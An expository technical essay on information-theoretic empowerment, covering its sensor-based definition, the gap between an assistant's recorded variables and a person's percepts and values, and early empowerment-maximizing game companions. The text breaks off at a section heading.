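# Measuring human empowerment through an assistant's variables instead of the human's perception

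## Empowerment as control over an agent's own sensors (2005–2014)

Empowerment is an information-theoretic measure, in bits, of how much an agent's actions can change what the agent later senses. The agent may be an animal, a robot, a simulated point on a grid or a person. Empowerment is zero if the agent's actions make no difference to what it later senses, and it rises with the number of outcomes the agent can reliably bring about and tell apart. Alexander Klyubin, Daniel Polani and Chrystopher Nehaniv, then at the University of Hertfordshire, introduced the measure in 2005 as a general-purpose motive for agents without a set task.

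Researchers later also used empowerment to build assistants that help a person without knowing their goals, by keeping that person's empowerment high. Such an assistant computes the person's empowerment rather than its own, usually over variables that it records itself, such as positions, images or program text. These variables need not match what the person perceives or cares about. How much this matters depends on which variable the original definition uses to measure an action's effects.

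### The loop of acting and sensing

Designers of adaptive systems usually write a new utility function, a rule for scoring situations, for each system and task. In *All Else Being Equal Be Empowered* (2005), Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv looked for a single function that would serve any agent. They drew on cases where having more options seems good whatever one wants: status in a group of chimpanzees, money, and the board game Othello, whose players do well to keep many moves open. Their companion paper of the same year, *Empowerment*, noted that different actions can have the same result, and that one action can have different results on different occasions. A measure of options therefore has to count results rather than actions, and because results are noisy, the counting needs information theory.

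Their model runs in discrete time steps and has three variables. $A_t$ is the agent's action at time $t$, $S_t$ is the reading of its sensor, or of all its sensors together, and $R_t$ is the world state, which covers the rest of the system, including the environment. The world state produces the reading, and the reading guides the action. The action and the world state together produce the next world state, $R_{t+1}$, which produces the next reading, $S_{t+1}$. An action can affect the sensor only through the world state, and the agent can observe the world only through the sensor.

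To find out what an agent could do rather than what it does, researchers cut the link from its sensor readings to its actions and let it choose its actions freely. In *Keep Your Options Open*, Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv (2008) compared this to removing the agent's controller and studying the empty shell. Cutting the link leaves a communication channel in which the actions are the signal sent and a later sensor reading is the signal received.

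Information theory has standard tools for such channels. The entropy of a variable, $H(Y) = -\sum_y p(y)\log_2 p(y)$, is the uncertainty about its value: one bit for a fair coin, two bits for a fair choice among four. Write $H(Y|X)$ for the average uncertainty about $Y$ that remains once one knows $X$. Mutual information is the difference,

$$I(X;Y) = H(Y) - H(Y|X),$$

or how many bits one variable tells about the other. Its value depends on how often the sender uses each signal. Channel capacity removes that dependence by taking the best case, the largest mutual information over all ways of choosing the input:

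$$C = \max_{p(x)} I(X;Y).$$

Maximizing over action distributions changes the numbers considerably. *Empowerment for Continuous Agent-Environment Systems* (Jung, Polani and Stone, 2012) gives the example of an agent with 100 actions, of which 99 lead to one state and the last leads to another. If the agent picks actions uniformly at random, the mutual information is only about 0.08 bits, because it rarely picks the odd action. The capacity is one bit, reached when the agent picks the odd action half the time and the two outcomes are equally likely. Traps have a similar effect. In a three-state example from the same paper, one state offers two distinct choices, but most long action sequences from it end in a state with no way out. The effective number of outcomes falls from 2 at one step to 1.14 at five steps under uniform choice, but stays at 2 under the maximizing choice.

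Empowerment applies this capacity to the loop. For a horizon of $n$ steps, Klyubin and colleagues defined it as

$$\mathfrak{E}_n = \max_{p(a_t,\dots,a_{t+n-1})} I(A_t,\dots,A_{t+n-1};\,S_{t+n}),$$

the most information that a sequence of $n$ actions can put into the sensor reading that follows it. The agent fixes the whole sequence in advance and gets no feedback on the way. A later variant by Philippe Capdepuy allows feedback, at the price of heavier mathematics.

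In a deterministic world the formula becomes simple. Each action sequence has exactly one result, so $H(S|A)$ is zero, and the maximum is the entropy of a reading that is equally likely to take any reachable value. Empowerment is then the base-2 logarithm of the number of distinguishable readings the agent can bring about. Take the first example in Klyubin and colleagues, an infinite grid without obstacles. At each step the agent moves to one of the four neighbouring cells or stays put, and its sensor reports its exact cell. One step gives five possible readings. Two steps give 25 action sequences but only 13 readings, since north-then-east ends in the same cell as east-then-north. In general the count is $2n^2+2n+1$. Now leave the grid and the actions as they are and give the agent a poorer sensor:

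| The sensor reports | 1 step | 2 steps | 5 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| the exact cell | log₂ 5 ≈ 2.32 bits | log₂ 13 ≈ 3.70 bits | log₂ 61 ≈ 5.93 bits |
| only the column | log₂ 3 ≈ 1.58 bits | log₂ 5 ≈ 2.32 bits | log₂ 11 ≈ 3.46 bits |
| only whether the agent is on its starting cell | 1 bit | 1 bit | 1 bit |

The agent can reach the same places in every row. The rows differ in the partition, which groups world states into classes whose members an observer treats as the same. Empowerment here counts the classes the agent can reach.

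### Why the sensor belongs to the definition

Channel capacity can be calculated between an agent's actions and any later variable, so someone has to choose the variable, and information theory does not require it to be the agent's sensor. Klyubin and colleagues illustrate the choice with a reader who can turn a page with either hand. The two actions have the same result if only the open page counts, but different results if what the reader sees and feels while turning also counts. In a second example, a neurosurgeon may notice that a person can make a particular neuron fire, but the person will never know they have this control unless they perceive the firing, directly or indirectly.

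They answered by defining what an agent does solely by what the agent perceives. They took the idea from the psychologist James Gibson, who argued that animals and humans view the world in terms of what they can perceive and do in it, not in terms of geometrical space. Influence does not count if it shows up only from a "god's eye view" or only to other agents, which rules out the neuron. This is what they meant by calling the measure agent-centric.

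The founders also had a practical motive: they wanted a quantity that could guide an organism from the inside, and an organism cannot use variables it has no access to. In *Empowerment*, a survey of the first eight years of work, Salge, Glackin and Polani (2013) list among the aims that the information an agent can acquire itself should ideally be enough to compute its empowerment. They describe the measure as a combination of two notions from control theory, controllability (influence on the world) and observability (perception of it). If either is missing, empowerment is zero. The founders also used simulated evolution to design sensors by this standard.

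Salge and colleagues also argue in their survey that empowerment is useful only if the sensor is limited. Suppose an agent senses its position and every action it has ever taken. Every action sequence then produces a different reading, so empowerment has the same value at every position, the logarithm of the number of sequences, and cannot rank one position above another. They call this the "Tragedy of the Greek Gods", after gods who know and can do everything and must take on limited human forms to interact meaningfully with the world. The argument shows that the outcome variable has to leave some information out, but not that the agent's own senses should determine what is left out.

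The formalism is more permissive than the philosophy behind it. In the companion paper, Klyubin and colleagues allow the momentary sensor reading to be replaced by any function of the variables downstream of the action. Their examples, a series of readings and the agent's memory, are both inside the agent. But the neuron is also downstream of the action, as is anything a camera across the room might record.

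### The world state in the sensor's place

Within a few years the sensor began to drop out of the formulas. Jung and colleagues open by explaining that empowerment counts only influence "that can be sensed by the agent sensors". Their formal definition, a few pages on, is

$$C(x) = \max_{p(a)} I(X';A\,|\,x),$$

where $x$ is the current state and $X'$ the state that follows. It contains no sensor variable. The change shows when one compares two balancing tasks. Klyubin and colleagues had computed empowerment for a pole hinged to a cart, a system with four state variables (the position and speed of the cart, the angle and angular speed of the pole), and had given the agent a reading of the angle alone, sorted into 101 bins. In the pendulum task of Jung and colleagues the outcome is the full state, a complete description of the modelled system, here angle and angular velocity together.

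Salge and colleagues keep the sensor in their definition of empowerment, and several of their examples depend on what the agent can sense, but elsewhere they treat sensor and state as the same thing. In their maze example, the sensor reports the agent's location, so they can describe empowerment as the logarithm of the number of states the agent can reach. Their account of how a controller picks its next action covers only fully observed states. Trendafilov and Polani (2019) state the assumption most plainly in *Information-theoretic Sensorimotor Foundations of Fitts' Law*. They define empowerment as the capacity from actions to perceptions $Y$, then set $Y$ equal to the world state $X$ "for simplicity". Because they are modelling a human arm reaching for a target, they are already assuming that a person perceives the true state.

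Empowerment over the full state is an upper bound on empowerment over the sensor, because actions reach the sensor only through the world, so the reading cannot carry more information about them than the world state does. The two are equal if the sensor tells all states apart, as it does for the simulated agent of Jung and colleagues, which observes the current state at every step. In a deterministic world with a known starting state, they are equal even if the sensor misses parts of the state, as long as the actions cannot affect those parts.

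The first experiments by Klyubin and colleagues show that changing the variables used to measure empowerment can be harmless or harmful. They computed five-step empowerment on a grid containing a box. When the box was immovable, the values ran from 5.86 to 5.93 bits whether or not the agent could perceive the box, since its position never changed. When the agent could push the box and perceive it, the values rose to as much as 7.79 bits near the box, because paths to the same cell could now leave the box in different places. When the agent could push the box but not perceive it, the value was 5.93 bits in every cell. An agent that moves towards higher empowerment would therefore go to the box if it could perceive it, but would have no reason to move if it couldn't, even though its actions could affect the world in the same ways. The absolute value hardly matters to such an agent, so the change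 of variables does harm when it alters which situation has the highest empowerment.

With continuous variables, empowerment still depends on how finely the sensor distinguishes states. In a noiseless simulation, nearly any two actions lead to slightly different states, and if every such difference counts, empowerment is at its maximum everywhere. Jung and colleagues therefore add artificial noise to the state, which they say can be interpreted as limited resolution of the actions or the sensors. Too little noise leaves all outcomes distinct and too much makes them indistinguishable, and the team found workable settings by trial and error. Sorting the values into bins raises the same issue. Salge and colleagues imagine an agent that moves along a line in steps of 0.2 while the modeller rounds its position to whole numbers. The agent seems more empowered at 1.5 than at 1.0, because from 1.5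 it can land in two different bins. This difference is real if the agent's own sensor rounds this way, but an artefact if only the modeller does.

The calculation also uses the world state as its starting point. Suppose a switch's wiring changes at random from day to day, so that "up" turns a lamp on half the time and off the other half. A person who knows today's wiring has one bit of empowerment over the lamp. Someone who doesn't know it has zero, even though they can see the lamp just as well, because for them the lamp's state carries no information about the switch's position. Klyubin and colleagues therefore distinguish an "objective" variant, which starts from the true state, from a "subjective" one, which starts from what the agent can infer from its sensor history. The two coincide if the sensor has access to the full state.

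Papers still differ on whether the outcome in empowerment is the agent's observation or the state. *Plasticity as the Mirror of Empowerment* (2025) restates the 2005 definition with the agent's observation as the outcome. *Thermodynamic Limits of Physical Intelligence* (2026) first allows the "state (or observations)" and then uses the sensor observation. *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power* (2026) reports the 2005 definition as a capacity to the endpoint state $S_n$, then models a human who observes the state. The notation adds to the confusion because $S$ stood for the sensor in 2005 and stands for the state in most of machine learning.

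### Whose readings?

Using the state in place of a single agent's sensor readings makes an assumption about how well that agent perceives its world. When an assistant computes a human's empowerment, there are two observers, and the assumption may hold for one but not the other. The formula uses the human's actions, but the outcomes could be either the human's sensor readings or the assistant's.

Human empowerment can be measured over three sets of variables. The assistant's observables are the variables that the assistant records or is given, whether or not the human perceives them. The human's percepts are what the human senses at a given time. The human's valued variables are the features of the world that the human cares about, perceived or not. Suppose a person on a sofa has a remote control with four buttons, each of which moves a blind in another room to a different position. The assistant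 logs the blind's position, so the person has two bits of empowerment over the assistant's observables. The person can't see the blind from the sofa, so they have zero bits over their percepts. They care only about whether the seedlings behind the blind get enough light, which happens in two of the four positions, so they have one bit over their valued variables.

All three figures are correct capacities for the same person, buttons and blind. Under the founders' rule, the answer is zero, at least until the horizon is long enough for the person to go and look. An assistant that reports two bits is in the same position as the neurosurgeon. The one-bit figure fits neither the founders' rule nor the assistant's report. Klyubin and colleagues saw their measure's main advantage as its independence from what actions or states mean, so their definition provides no way to single out the seedlings.

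## How the measurement changes when another observer's variables are used

The person on the sofa has two, one or zero bits of empowerment over the same blind, depending on whose variables describe the outcome. An assistant compares the person's empowerment under each action it could take, so the choice of variables matters when it changes which action gives the highest value.

Write $A$ for the human's action sequence, $X$ for the assistant's observables at the end of the horizon, $Y$ for the human's percepts at that moment and $V$ for the valued variables. Call each thing the assistant could do an option, to keep it apart from the human's actions. Every option $u$ gives the human a channel from $A$ to the later world, and with it three capacities:

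$$C_X(u)=\max_{p(a)} I(A;X\,|\,u),\qquad C_Y(u)=\max_{p(a)} I(A;Y\,|\,u),\qquad C_V(u)=\max_{p(a)} I(A;V\,|\,u).$$

Only some of these have names in the literature. *Thermodynamic Limits of Physical Intelligence* distinguishes "observation empowerment" from "state empowerment" and recommends that researchers flag the second, because it assumes access to the full state. Neither term fits a measurement based on an assistant's observables, because these don't come from the human's sensor and don't fully describe the world.

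### When the assistant's figure is an upper bound

Suppose the human's percept $Y$ can be computed from the assistant's record $X$, perhaps with random errors unrelated to the human's actions $A$. For example, the assistant might log the exact colour of a lamp that the human sees with poor eyesight. The percept then depends on the actions only through the record, which can be written as the chain $A \to X \to Y$. By the data-processing inequality, $Y$ cannot contain more information about $A$ than $X$ does.

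The proof takes a few lines. Write $I(A;Y|X)$ for what $Y$ tells about $A$ once one already knows $X$. One can split the information that $X$ and $Y$ together give about $A$ in two ways:

$$I(A;X)+I(A;Y|X)\;=\;I(A;Y)+I(A;X|Y).$$

In the chain, $Y$ adds no information about $A$ once $X$ is known, so $I(A;Y|X)=0$. Therefore $I(A;Y)=I(A;X)-I(A;X|Y)$, and since the last term cannot be negative, $I(A;Y)\le I(A;X)$ for every distribution of actions. Under the distribution that maximizes $I(A;Y)$, the actions share $C_Y$ bits with $Y$ and at least as many with $X$. Since $C_X$ is the maximum of $I(A;X)$ over all distributions, $C_Y\le C_X$. The same argument gives $C_V\le C_X$ whenever one can compute the valued variable from the assistant's record, as with the seedlings and the blind.

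The lamp shows how large the difference can be. The human presses one of two buttons, and the lamp turns red or green accordingly. The assistant logs the colour without error, so $C_X$ is one bit. The human mistakes each colour for the other 11% of the time. If they press the buttons equally often, $H(Y)$ is one bit, and the uncertainty about $Y$ that remains once one knows the button is

$$-0.11\log_2 0.11-0.89\log_2 0.89\approx 0.50 \text{ bits},$$

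so $C_Y\approx 0.50$. Seeing the right colour 89% of the time is worth only half a bit. Even that half bit is generous to a person who presses once. As *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power* notes, a capacity is a statement about coding over many repeated uses. Two presses of a half-bit channel carry about one reliable bit if sender and receiver use long error-correcting codes, which nobody does with a lamp.

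The bound depends on the chain, which can break in two places. One is the human's own body. *Prediction and Empowerment* (Csaky, 2026) proves the bound for an observation and the full state, but has to exclude agents that write directly into their own sensors. People constantly do something similar when they feel their own movements. If someone presses a button on a four-button remote control with dead batteries, nothing in the room changes, so an assistant watching the room reports zero bits. But the person can feel which of the four buttons they pressed, which gives two bits if touch counts as part of the percept.

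The measurement can also fail in a more ordinary way, when the assistant's variables leave out something the user perceives. An assistant might steer a powered wheelchair and record only the chair's location. It can leave its user in the hallway, from where they can reach four equally warm rooms, or beside the thermostat, where they can set any of four temperatures that they can feel apart and then either stay put or roll to the window. By location, the hallway gives $\log_2 4 = 2$ bits and the thermostat $\log_2 2 = 1$ bit. The user also feels warmth, so for them the thermostat gives $\log_2(2\times 4)=3$ bits, while the hallway still gives two. The assistant's figure for the thermostat is two bits too low, so it takes the user to the hallway.

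The pushable box example of Klyubin and colleagues had the same structure, with a location sensor that didn't detect the box. *Changing the Environment Based on Empowerment as Intrinsic Motivation* (2014) adds that such a limit can come from the sensor itself or from a choice to count only part of its output, and that counting only location makes empowerment depend only on future location. An assistant that restricts its measure of a human's empowerment in this way narrows the human's interests, whereas an agent measuring its own empowerment would narrow its own.

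Without a chain in either direction, no inequality is guaranteed. If the human controls two independent switches, and the assistant records one while the human perceives the other, either capacity can be made as large as one likes by adding positions to its switch. The bound can still hold without a chain. *Coarse-graining and the Blackwell Order* (Rauh, 2017) describes pairs of channels in which one output carries less information than the other for every distribution of inputs, although no processing of the second output would reproduce the first. The bound holds for those pairs, but a designer would have to check it channel by channel.

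### A valid bound can rank the options wrongly

The assistant's overestimate can be harmful. Even if $C_X$ is never below $C_Y$, raising $C_X$ does not necessarily make room for $C_Y$ to rise. An example with two options shows why.

Suppose a person stands in a hallway with four closed doors and a sealed cabinet, beside which are buttons that spring back after each press. Under the first option, the assistant opens the doors, and the person can walk into any of four rooms. Both the person and the assistant can tell the rooms apart, so the person's empowerment is two bits whether it is computed from the person's perception or the assistant's variables. Under the second option, the assistant leaves the doors shut and connects the buttons to the cabinet, so that the person can put its contents into any of eight arrangements. A sensor inside the cabinet reports the arrangement to the assistant,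 so empowerment is three bits when computed from the assistant's variables. It is zero bits when computed from the person's perception, because the person sees the same closed cabinet whatever they press. In both cases, the person's percept can be computed from the assistant's record, and the perception-based value is no greater than the assistant-based value ($2\le 2$ and $0\le 3$). An assistant that maximizes the value computed from its own variables will therefore connect the buttons and leave the doors shut.

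Noise can have the same effect without hiding anything completely. Suppose the choice is between one bright lamp, which the human always sees correctly, and two dim lamps, each with its own pair of buttons. The assistant counts one bit for the bright lamp and two for the dim ones. Capacities of independent channels add up, so if the human misreads each dim lamp 11% of the time, the pair gives the human about $0.50+0.50=1.00$ bit, as much as the bright lamp. At 15%, each dim lamp gives 0.39 bits and the pair gives 0.78, so the human is better off with the bright lamp, but the assistant still prefers the dim ones.

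| Option | Assistant's observables, $C_X$ | Human's percepts, $C_Y$ | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| open four rooms | 2 bits | 2 bits | 0 |
| connect the cabinet | 3 bits | 0 bits | 3 |
| wheelchair in the hallway | 2 bits | 2 bits | 0 |
| wheelchair by the thermostat | 1 bit | 3 bits | −2 |
| one bright lamp | 1 bit | 1 bit | 0 |
| two dim lamps, 15% confusion | 2 bits | 0.78 bits | 1.22 |

Csaky bounds the differences in the last column. The assistant's capacity can exceed the human's by at most the uncertainty about $X$ that remains once $Y$ is known, and can fall short of it by at most the uncertainty about $Y$ that remains once $X$ is known. Each uncertainty is the largest that any way of choosing the actions can produce. The cabinet reaches the first limit, which is three bits because knowing that the cabinet is closed reveals nothing about its contents. The thermostat reaches the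 second, which is two bits because knowing where the wheelchair stands leaves two bits of uncertainty about the temperature.

When choosing between options, the possible loss depends on how much the difference between the two measures varies across the options, not on its size at any one of them. The wheelchair assistant picks the hallway, where its figure agrees exactly with the user's, but the choice is wrong because of what the assistant missed at the thermostat. Csaky proves that when one measure is maximized, the loss by another measure is at most the spread of their difference across all the options, and that the spread alone gives no tighter guarantee. In the hallway example the difference runs from −2 to 0, a spread of two bits. With only two options, the exact loss is the spread minus the margin by which the assistant preferred its choice. That margin is one bit in all three pairs,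 so the human loses two bits in the cabinet example, one bit in the hallway example and 0.22 bits in the dim lamps example.

An error that is the same for every option does not change how the assistant ranks them. For example, if the assistant's variables include a switch that the human can flip under every option but never notices, all its empowerment estimates are one bit too high, but their order is still right. An assistant that looks accurate in tests may still choose badly if the tests do not cover the options it rejected.

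### Some observer disagrees with almost any ranking

In deterministic worlds, we can determine exactly whether ordinary pairs of options are safer than the invented rooms and lamps in these examples. Suppose that, from a known starting state, the human can reach any state in the set $R_1$ under option 1 and any state in $R_2$ under option 2. An observer is again a partition of the states, and an option's score is the base-2 logarithm of the number of classes that contain at least one reachable state.

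If $R_1$ and $R_2$ each hold at least two states and neither contains the other, then either option can have the higher empowerment, depending on the partition.

*Proof.* Merge all of $R_1$ into one class and leave every other state in a class of its own. Option 1 now scores $\log_2 1=0$ bits. Since $R_1$ does not contain $R_2$, at least one state of $R_2$ lies outside the merged class. If the two sets overlap, $R_2$ touches the merged class and at least one more. If they don't overlap, all the states of $R_2$ have separate classes, and there are at least two of them. Either way option 2 scores at least one bit. Exchanging the two sets in this argument gives the partition that favours option 1. ∎

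An option must have at least two reachable states because an option with only one scores zero for every observer, so no partition can make it outscore another option.

The ranking is safe only when one set contains the other. If $R_2$ contains $R_1$, it touches every class that $R_1$ touches, so option 2 scores at least as high under every partition, although some partitions will produce a tie. An assistant can use this by adding possibilities without removing any. If it opened the four doors and connected the cabinet as well, and the person could still leave the buttons alone or stay in the hallway, the combined option would contain both of the original ones and score at least as high as either, even if the assistant were wrong about what the person perceives. Most decisions about assistance involve a trade, however, because the wheelchair can't be in two places. The guarantee also requires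 the same partition under both options, so it doesn't cover an assistant that alters what the human sees. *Thermodynamic Limits of Physical Intelligence* similarly requires researchers who compare empowerment between systems to report how coarsely they group the outcomes and to hold the grouping fixed.

The reversal result shows that some partition reverses the order, which is weaker than showing that a given person's partition does. If an observer sorts the twelve end states (four rooms and eight arrangements) into four classes at random, the option with eight states reaches more classes about 69% of the time. The two options tie about 26% of the time, and the order reverses only about 5% of the time. If human perception were random in this way, the assistant's larger count would be a decent guide to which option reaches more of the person's classes.

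But human perception misses whole blocks of states at once. A closed cabinet door hides the differences among all eight arrangements, which gives exactly the partition used in the proof. Walls, distance and files that the user never opens also hide whole blocks. An assistant with many sensors is likely to record many such blocks, and larger blocks score higher.

Most real worlds are noisy, and there the reachable set gives way to a collection of probability distributions, one for each action the human could take. Let $W_u(s|a)$ be the probability that action sequence $a$ leads to state $s$ under option $u$. The counterpart of containment is that the human could use option 2 to imitate option 1, by picking among the actions of option 2 at random with suitable probabilities:

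$$W_1(s|a)=\sum_{a'}W_2(s|a')\,K(a'|a).$$

A switch that slips one time in ten is a simple case, because anyone with a reliable version can reproduce its behaviour by deliberately flipping it the wrong way one time in ten. The ranking then holds for every fixed observer, noisy or not, by the data-processing inequality applied at the other end of the channel. Passing the best way of choosing actions under option 1 through $K$ gives a way of choosing actions under option 2 that conveys at least as much to the observer, so $C_Y(1)\le C_Y(2)$. The same holds for $C_X$ and $C_V$.

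Nasser (2017), in *On the Input-Degradedness and Input-Equivalence Between Channels*, gives a geometric test for this relation. Each action's distribution over states is a point, and an option's points and all their mixtures form a region. Option 2 can imitate option 1 if and only if option 2's region contains option 1's. In a deterministic world, each action leads to one state, so the test reduces to whether the set of states reachable under option 2 contains the set reachable under option 1.

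If the second channel can imitate the first, its capacity is at least as large, but I know of no reason to expect imitation to be possible often. Nasser also proves a converse in terms of success rates. Suppose a receiver uses a fixed rule to guess the sender's message from the outcome. If the sender can do at least as well with the second channel as with the first, for every such rule and every distribution of messages, then the second channel can imitate the first. So if the second channel cannot imitate the first, the sender does better with the first for some rule and some distribution of messages, even if receivers with other rules would do better with the second.

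### Perceiving and valuing

So far, the human's percepts have been the standard for judging the assistant's empowerment figure. The founders' definition supports that choice, but it doesn't show that an assistant should count percepts. Some papers skip this question by using one symbol for both what an agent perceives and what it wants to control. In *Multi-Agent Empowerment and Emergence of Complex Behavior in Groups* (2026), a "sensor" is a matrix that selects "the components the agent seeks to control". This causes no problem for a simulated agent whose designer decides what it senses and what it wants. But a person's percepts may leave out things they care about and include things they don't.

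An assistant could do one of two things for a person whose relative is sick on another continent. It could keep a phone line open to the relative's doctor so the person can choose between two treatments, only one of which would restore the relative's health. The person would never hear the result. Or it could bring a picture frame that can show any of sixteen patterns, which the person can tell apart but finds equally dull. The phone line gives the person one bit of empowerment over the relative's health, the variable they value, and none over their percepts. The frame gives four bits over percepts and none over the relative's health. Measuring through a camera in the room would also give four bits for the frame and none for the phone line, so replacing the assistant's observables with the person's percepts would not correct the mistake.

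Someone who defends measuring empowerment through the human's perception can cite the founders' rule, which excluded the unperceived neuron. But the founders had a practical motive for that rule, and it no longer applies when an assistant computes empowerment from outside the human. Without that motive, the rule is only a definition, and it gives the relative's health no weight.

The better reply is that control one never perceives is hard to learn and use. The person in the hallway can't discover which button produces which arrangement, so three bits of control are little use to them. Csaky proves a related result. If an agent's information leaves two states of the world open, and no single sequence of actions reaches the target from both, the agent has no guarantee of reaching it, even if it could do so from either state with full knowledge. But this argument is about what people know when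 they choose. The doctor can explain beforehand what each treatment does, so the choice is well informed even though the patient never perceives the result. Perception matters here as a source of knowledge before people choose, which is compatible with counting outcomes by what the person values.

*Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power* gives an example of the reverse case, perceiving without valuing. A human has one of four possible goals, and a robot has two options. It can block the goals and let the human play with a board of seven toggles, or freeze the toggles and let the human pursue the goal. The human has three steps and can flip at most one toggle at each, so the board allows $8^3$ histories, or nine bits. With the goals unblocked, the human can reach one of four goals at one of three times, or none at all, which makes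 13 histories, or about 3.70 bits. A robot that maximizes empowerment therefore chooses the board, even though the human can never reach their goal there and would always reach it under the other option. Adding toggles or steps can make the difference in empowerment arbitrarily large.

The example assumes that the human sees the whole state, so correcting for perception would not lower the board's score. Counting only which goal the human has reached by the end, if any, would lower it to zero and give the other option $\log_2 5\approx 2.32$ bits. The paper illustrates this with a room, where people care about whether it is clean and not about the position of each dust particle. The same problem can arise when an agent acts for itself. In one of Csaky's benchmarks, such an agent can either inspect a hidden four-bit variable that its task depends on or set an unrelated eight-bit one. Maximizing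 empowerment leads it to set the unrelated variable, so it has to guess the hidden one and is right one time in sixteen.

The two kinds of error call for different evidence. To correct for perception, one can show a person two outcomes and see whether they notice a difference. This experiment doesn't measure whether the person values that difference. The owner of the picture frame, for example, would be able to tell all sixteen patterns apart. Csaky calls the choice of which distinctions should count "a normative task-design problem", and for an assistant that choice concerns another person's interests.

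Even with the right valued variable, capacity treats all distinctions in that variable alike. *Shannon's comparison of channels characterized by optimal decision making* (Lämmel and Shikhman, 2019) repeats an example from the literature on comparing channels. A receiver has to guess which of two equally likely signals a sender chose, and earns 2 for correctly guessing the first signal and 1 for the second. One channel corrupts the first signal 10% of the time and never the second, and the other channel does the opposite. They have the same capacity because they differ only in which signal is which, but the receiver earns 1.40 on average with the first channel and 1.45 with the second. When the stakes are unequal, earnings depend on which signal is corrupted, which capacity does not measure.

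In *The Geometry of Empowerment*, Ji, Levine and colleagues (2026) examine how well empowerment can stand in for the ability to get what one values when nobody knows in advance what that is. They study an agent that observes the state fully and learns its rewards only after arriving somewhere. In worlds with finitely many states, and with rewards drawn so that no state is favoured, they prove that the average reward the agent can then secure is at least proportional to the empowerment of the place where it arrived. This is the best general argument for maximizing empowerment on behalf of someone whose goals are unknown, but the result is only a lower bound. In one of their examples, the agent can reliably reach either of two end states from one starting point, and can less reliably reach any of three from another. Empowerment is higher at the first starting point, but the average reward is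 higher at the second.

Two further results by Ji and colleagues drop the favourable assumptions. If rewards vary more along some features of the world than along others, an agent can have arbitrarily large empowerment in a place but almost no ability to obtain reward, because the features it controls there have little effect on reward. In continuous worlds, an agent can have any number of perfectly distinguishable behaviours whose outcomes are so close together that any smoothly varying reward gives them nearly the same value. People rarely care equally about all features of the world, and the variables that assistants record are often continuous, so both results are relevant to the methods researchers later built.

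## The first assistants that measured someone else's empowerment (2016–2017)

The first researchers to build assistants around another agent's empowerment kept that agent's sensor in the formula. The formula measured what the human could bring about and then perceive, as the original definition of empowerment requires. But calculating this required a description of what the human perceives, which the designers wrote themselves.

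In *Supportive and Antagonistic Behaviour in Distributed Computational Creativity via Coupled Empowerment Maximisation* (2016), Guckelsberger, Salge and colleagues proposed coupled empowerment maximisation for software that draws or plays music with people. An agent following this principle chooses actions that raise its own empowerment and also raise the empowerment of others, or lower the others' empowerment if the designer wants an opponent. They described behaviours that might result but ran no experiments. In the same year, Guckelsberger, Salge and Colton applied the principle to a companion for the player of a computer game in *Intrinsically Motivated General Companion NPCs via Coupled Empowerment Maximisation*.

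### A companion in a dungeon game

Game developers usually script companion characters by hand, and the scripts fail when the level or the rules change. Guckelsberger, Salge and Colton wanted a companion that could help in any game without a model of the player's goals. They gave it three duties: keep the player able to play, support the player without getting in the way, and stay alive so it could keep helping.

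Write $A^P$ and $A^C$ for sequences of $n$ actions by the player and the companion, and $S^P$ and $S^C$ for their sensor readings at the end of the horizon. The method uses three capacities, each computed from a given state of the game:

$$\mathfrak E^P=\max_{p(a^P)} I(A^P;S^P),\qquad \mathfrak E^C=\max_{p(a^C)} I(A^C;S^C),\qquad \mathfrak E^T=\max_{p(a^C)} I(A^C;S^P).$$

$\mathfrak E^P$ is the player's empowerment and $\mathfrak E^C$ is the companion's own. $\mathfrak E^T$, called transfer empowerment, measures how much the companion's actions can change what the player senses. It is meant to keep the companion where it can help, which may be at the other end of the level if, for example, the companion can unlock doors from a terminal there.

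The companion takes the option $u$ with the highest weighted sum

$$0.5\;\mathbb E[\mathfrak E^P\,|\,u]\;+\;0.2\;\mathbb E[\mathfrak E^C\,|\,u]\;+\;0.3\;\mathbb E[\mathfrak E^T\,|\,u],$$

where $\mathbb E$ is the average over the states that may follow. Guckelsberger and colleagues found the weights by trial and set the horizon to two actions. To score an option, the companion simulates it together with the enemies' replies, and computes the player's empowerment in the states where the player would move next. It then simulates every move the player could make, treats all of them as equally likely, and computes the other two capacities in the states that result. The calculation thus contains two different pictures of the player's behaviour. Within $\mathfrak E^P$ the player may choose actions in whatever way conveys the most information, but when the companion forecasts the player's next move,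 the player acts at random.

The test game is a small dungeon of rooms and corridors in which each character can move one cell, shoot or do nothing. Enemies always chase or shoot at the nearest non-enemy character. In the first scenario, an enemy is about to shoot the player. Any positive weight on the player's empowerment makes the companion kill the enemy, whatever the other two weights are, because a dead player has no empowerment. In the second scenario, the player walks through a narrow corridor into another room. The companion can move in only two directions in the corridor, which lowers its own empowerment. It would stay in the middle of the first room if it considered only that term, but transfer empowerment makes it follow the player. In the third scenario, the companion stays close to the player but stands diagonally from them, where it does not block their movement.

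In the last scenario, the player and the companion are both under attack. If the player can survive a hit, the companion first escapes its own attacker, letting the player take the damage, then kills the player's attacker and finally its own. If the player has only one health point left, the companion sacrifices itself to save the player.

At first, the companion protected the player only when its horizon was longer than the player's remaining health. Salge said in Quanta Magazine's *How to Build a Robot That Wants to Change the World* (2017) that a player with ten health points could lose eight or nine without the companion reacting, and that the companion sometimes shot the player. The player's sensor reading included health, so the companion had that information. But losing those points did not lower the player's empowerment, because a player with three health points can move to as many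 cells as a player with ten.

The designers fixed this by changing the modelled effects of actions while keeping the same outcome variable. If a character has a fraction $\gamma$ of its full health, each action has its normal effect with probability $\gamma$ and otherwise leads to a default state, such as the result of doing nothing. For example, a character in an open room that can step in four directions or stay put has a one-step empowerment of $\log_2 5\approx 2.32$ bits at full health. At half health, every step fails half the time, and empowerment falls to exactly one bit. The companion now protects the player's health because the calculation treats injury as a loss of control. The formula leaves out the other reasons players presumably have for minding the loss of health.

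The companion also kept out of the player's line of fire, because it predicted that the player would act at random and so might well shoot it. Salge compared this to assuming that the human is "kind of a psychopath". The designers added a trust rule that excludes from the companion's predictions any player action likely to reduce its empowerment to zero. Guckelsberger and colleagues regard the health rule as a shortcut that a longer horizon would make unnecessary, but they consider some form of trust strictly necessary for supportive behaviour.

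### What the player was supposed to sense

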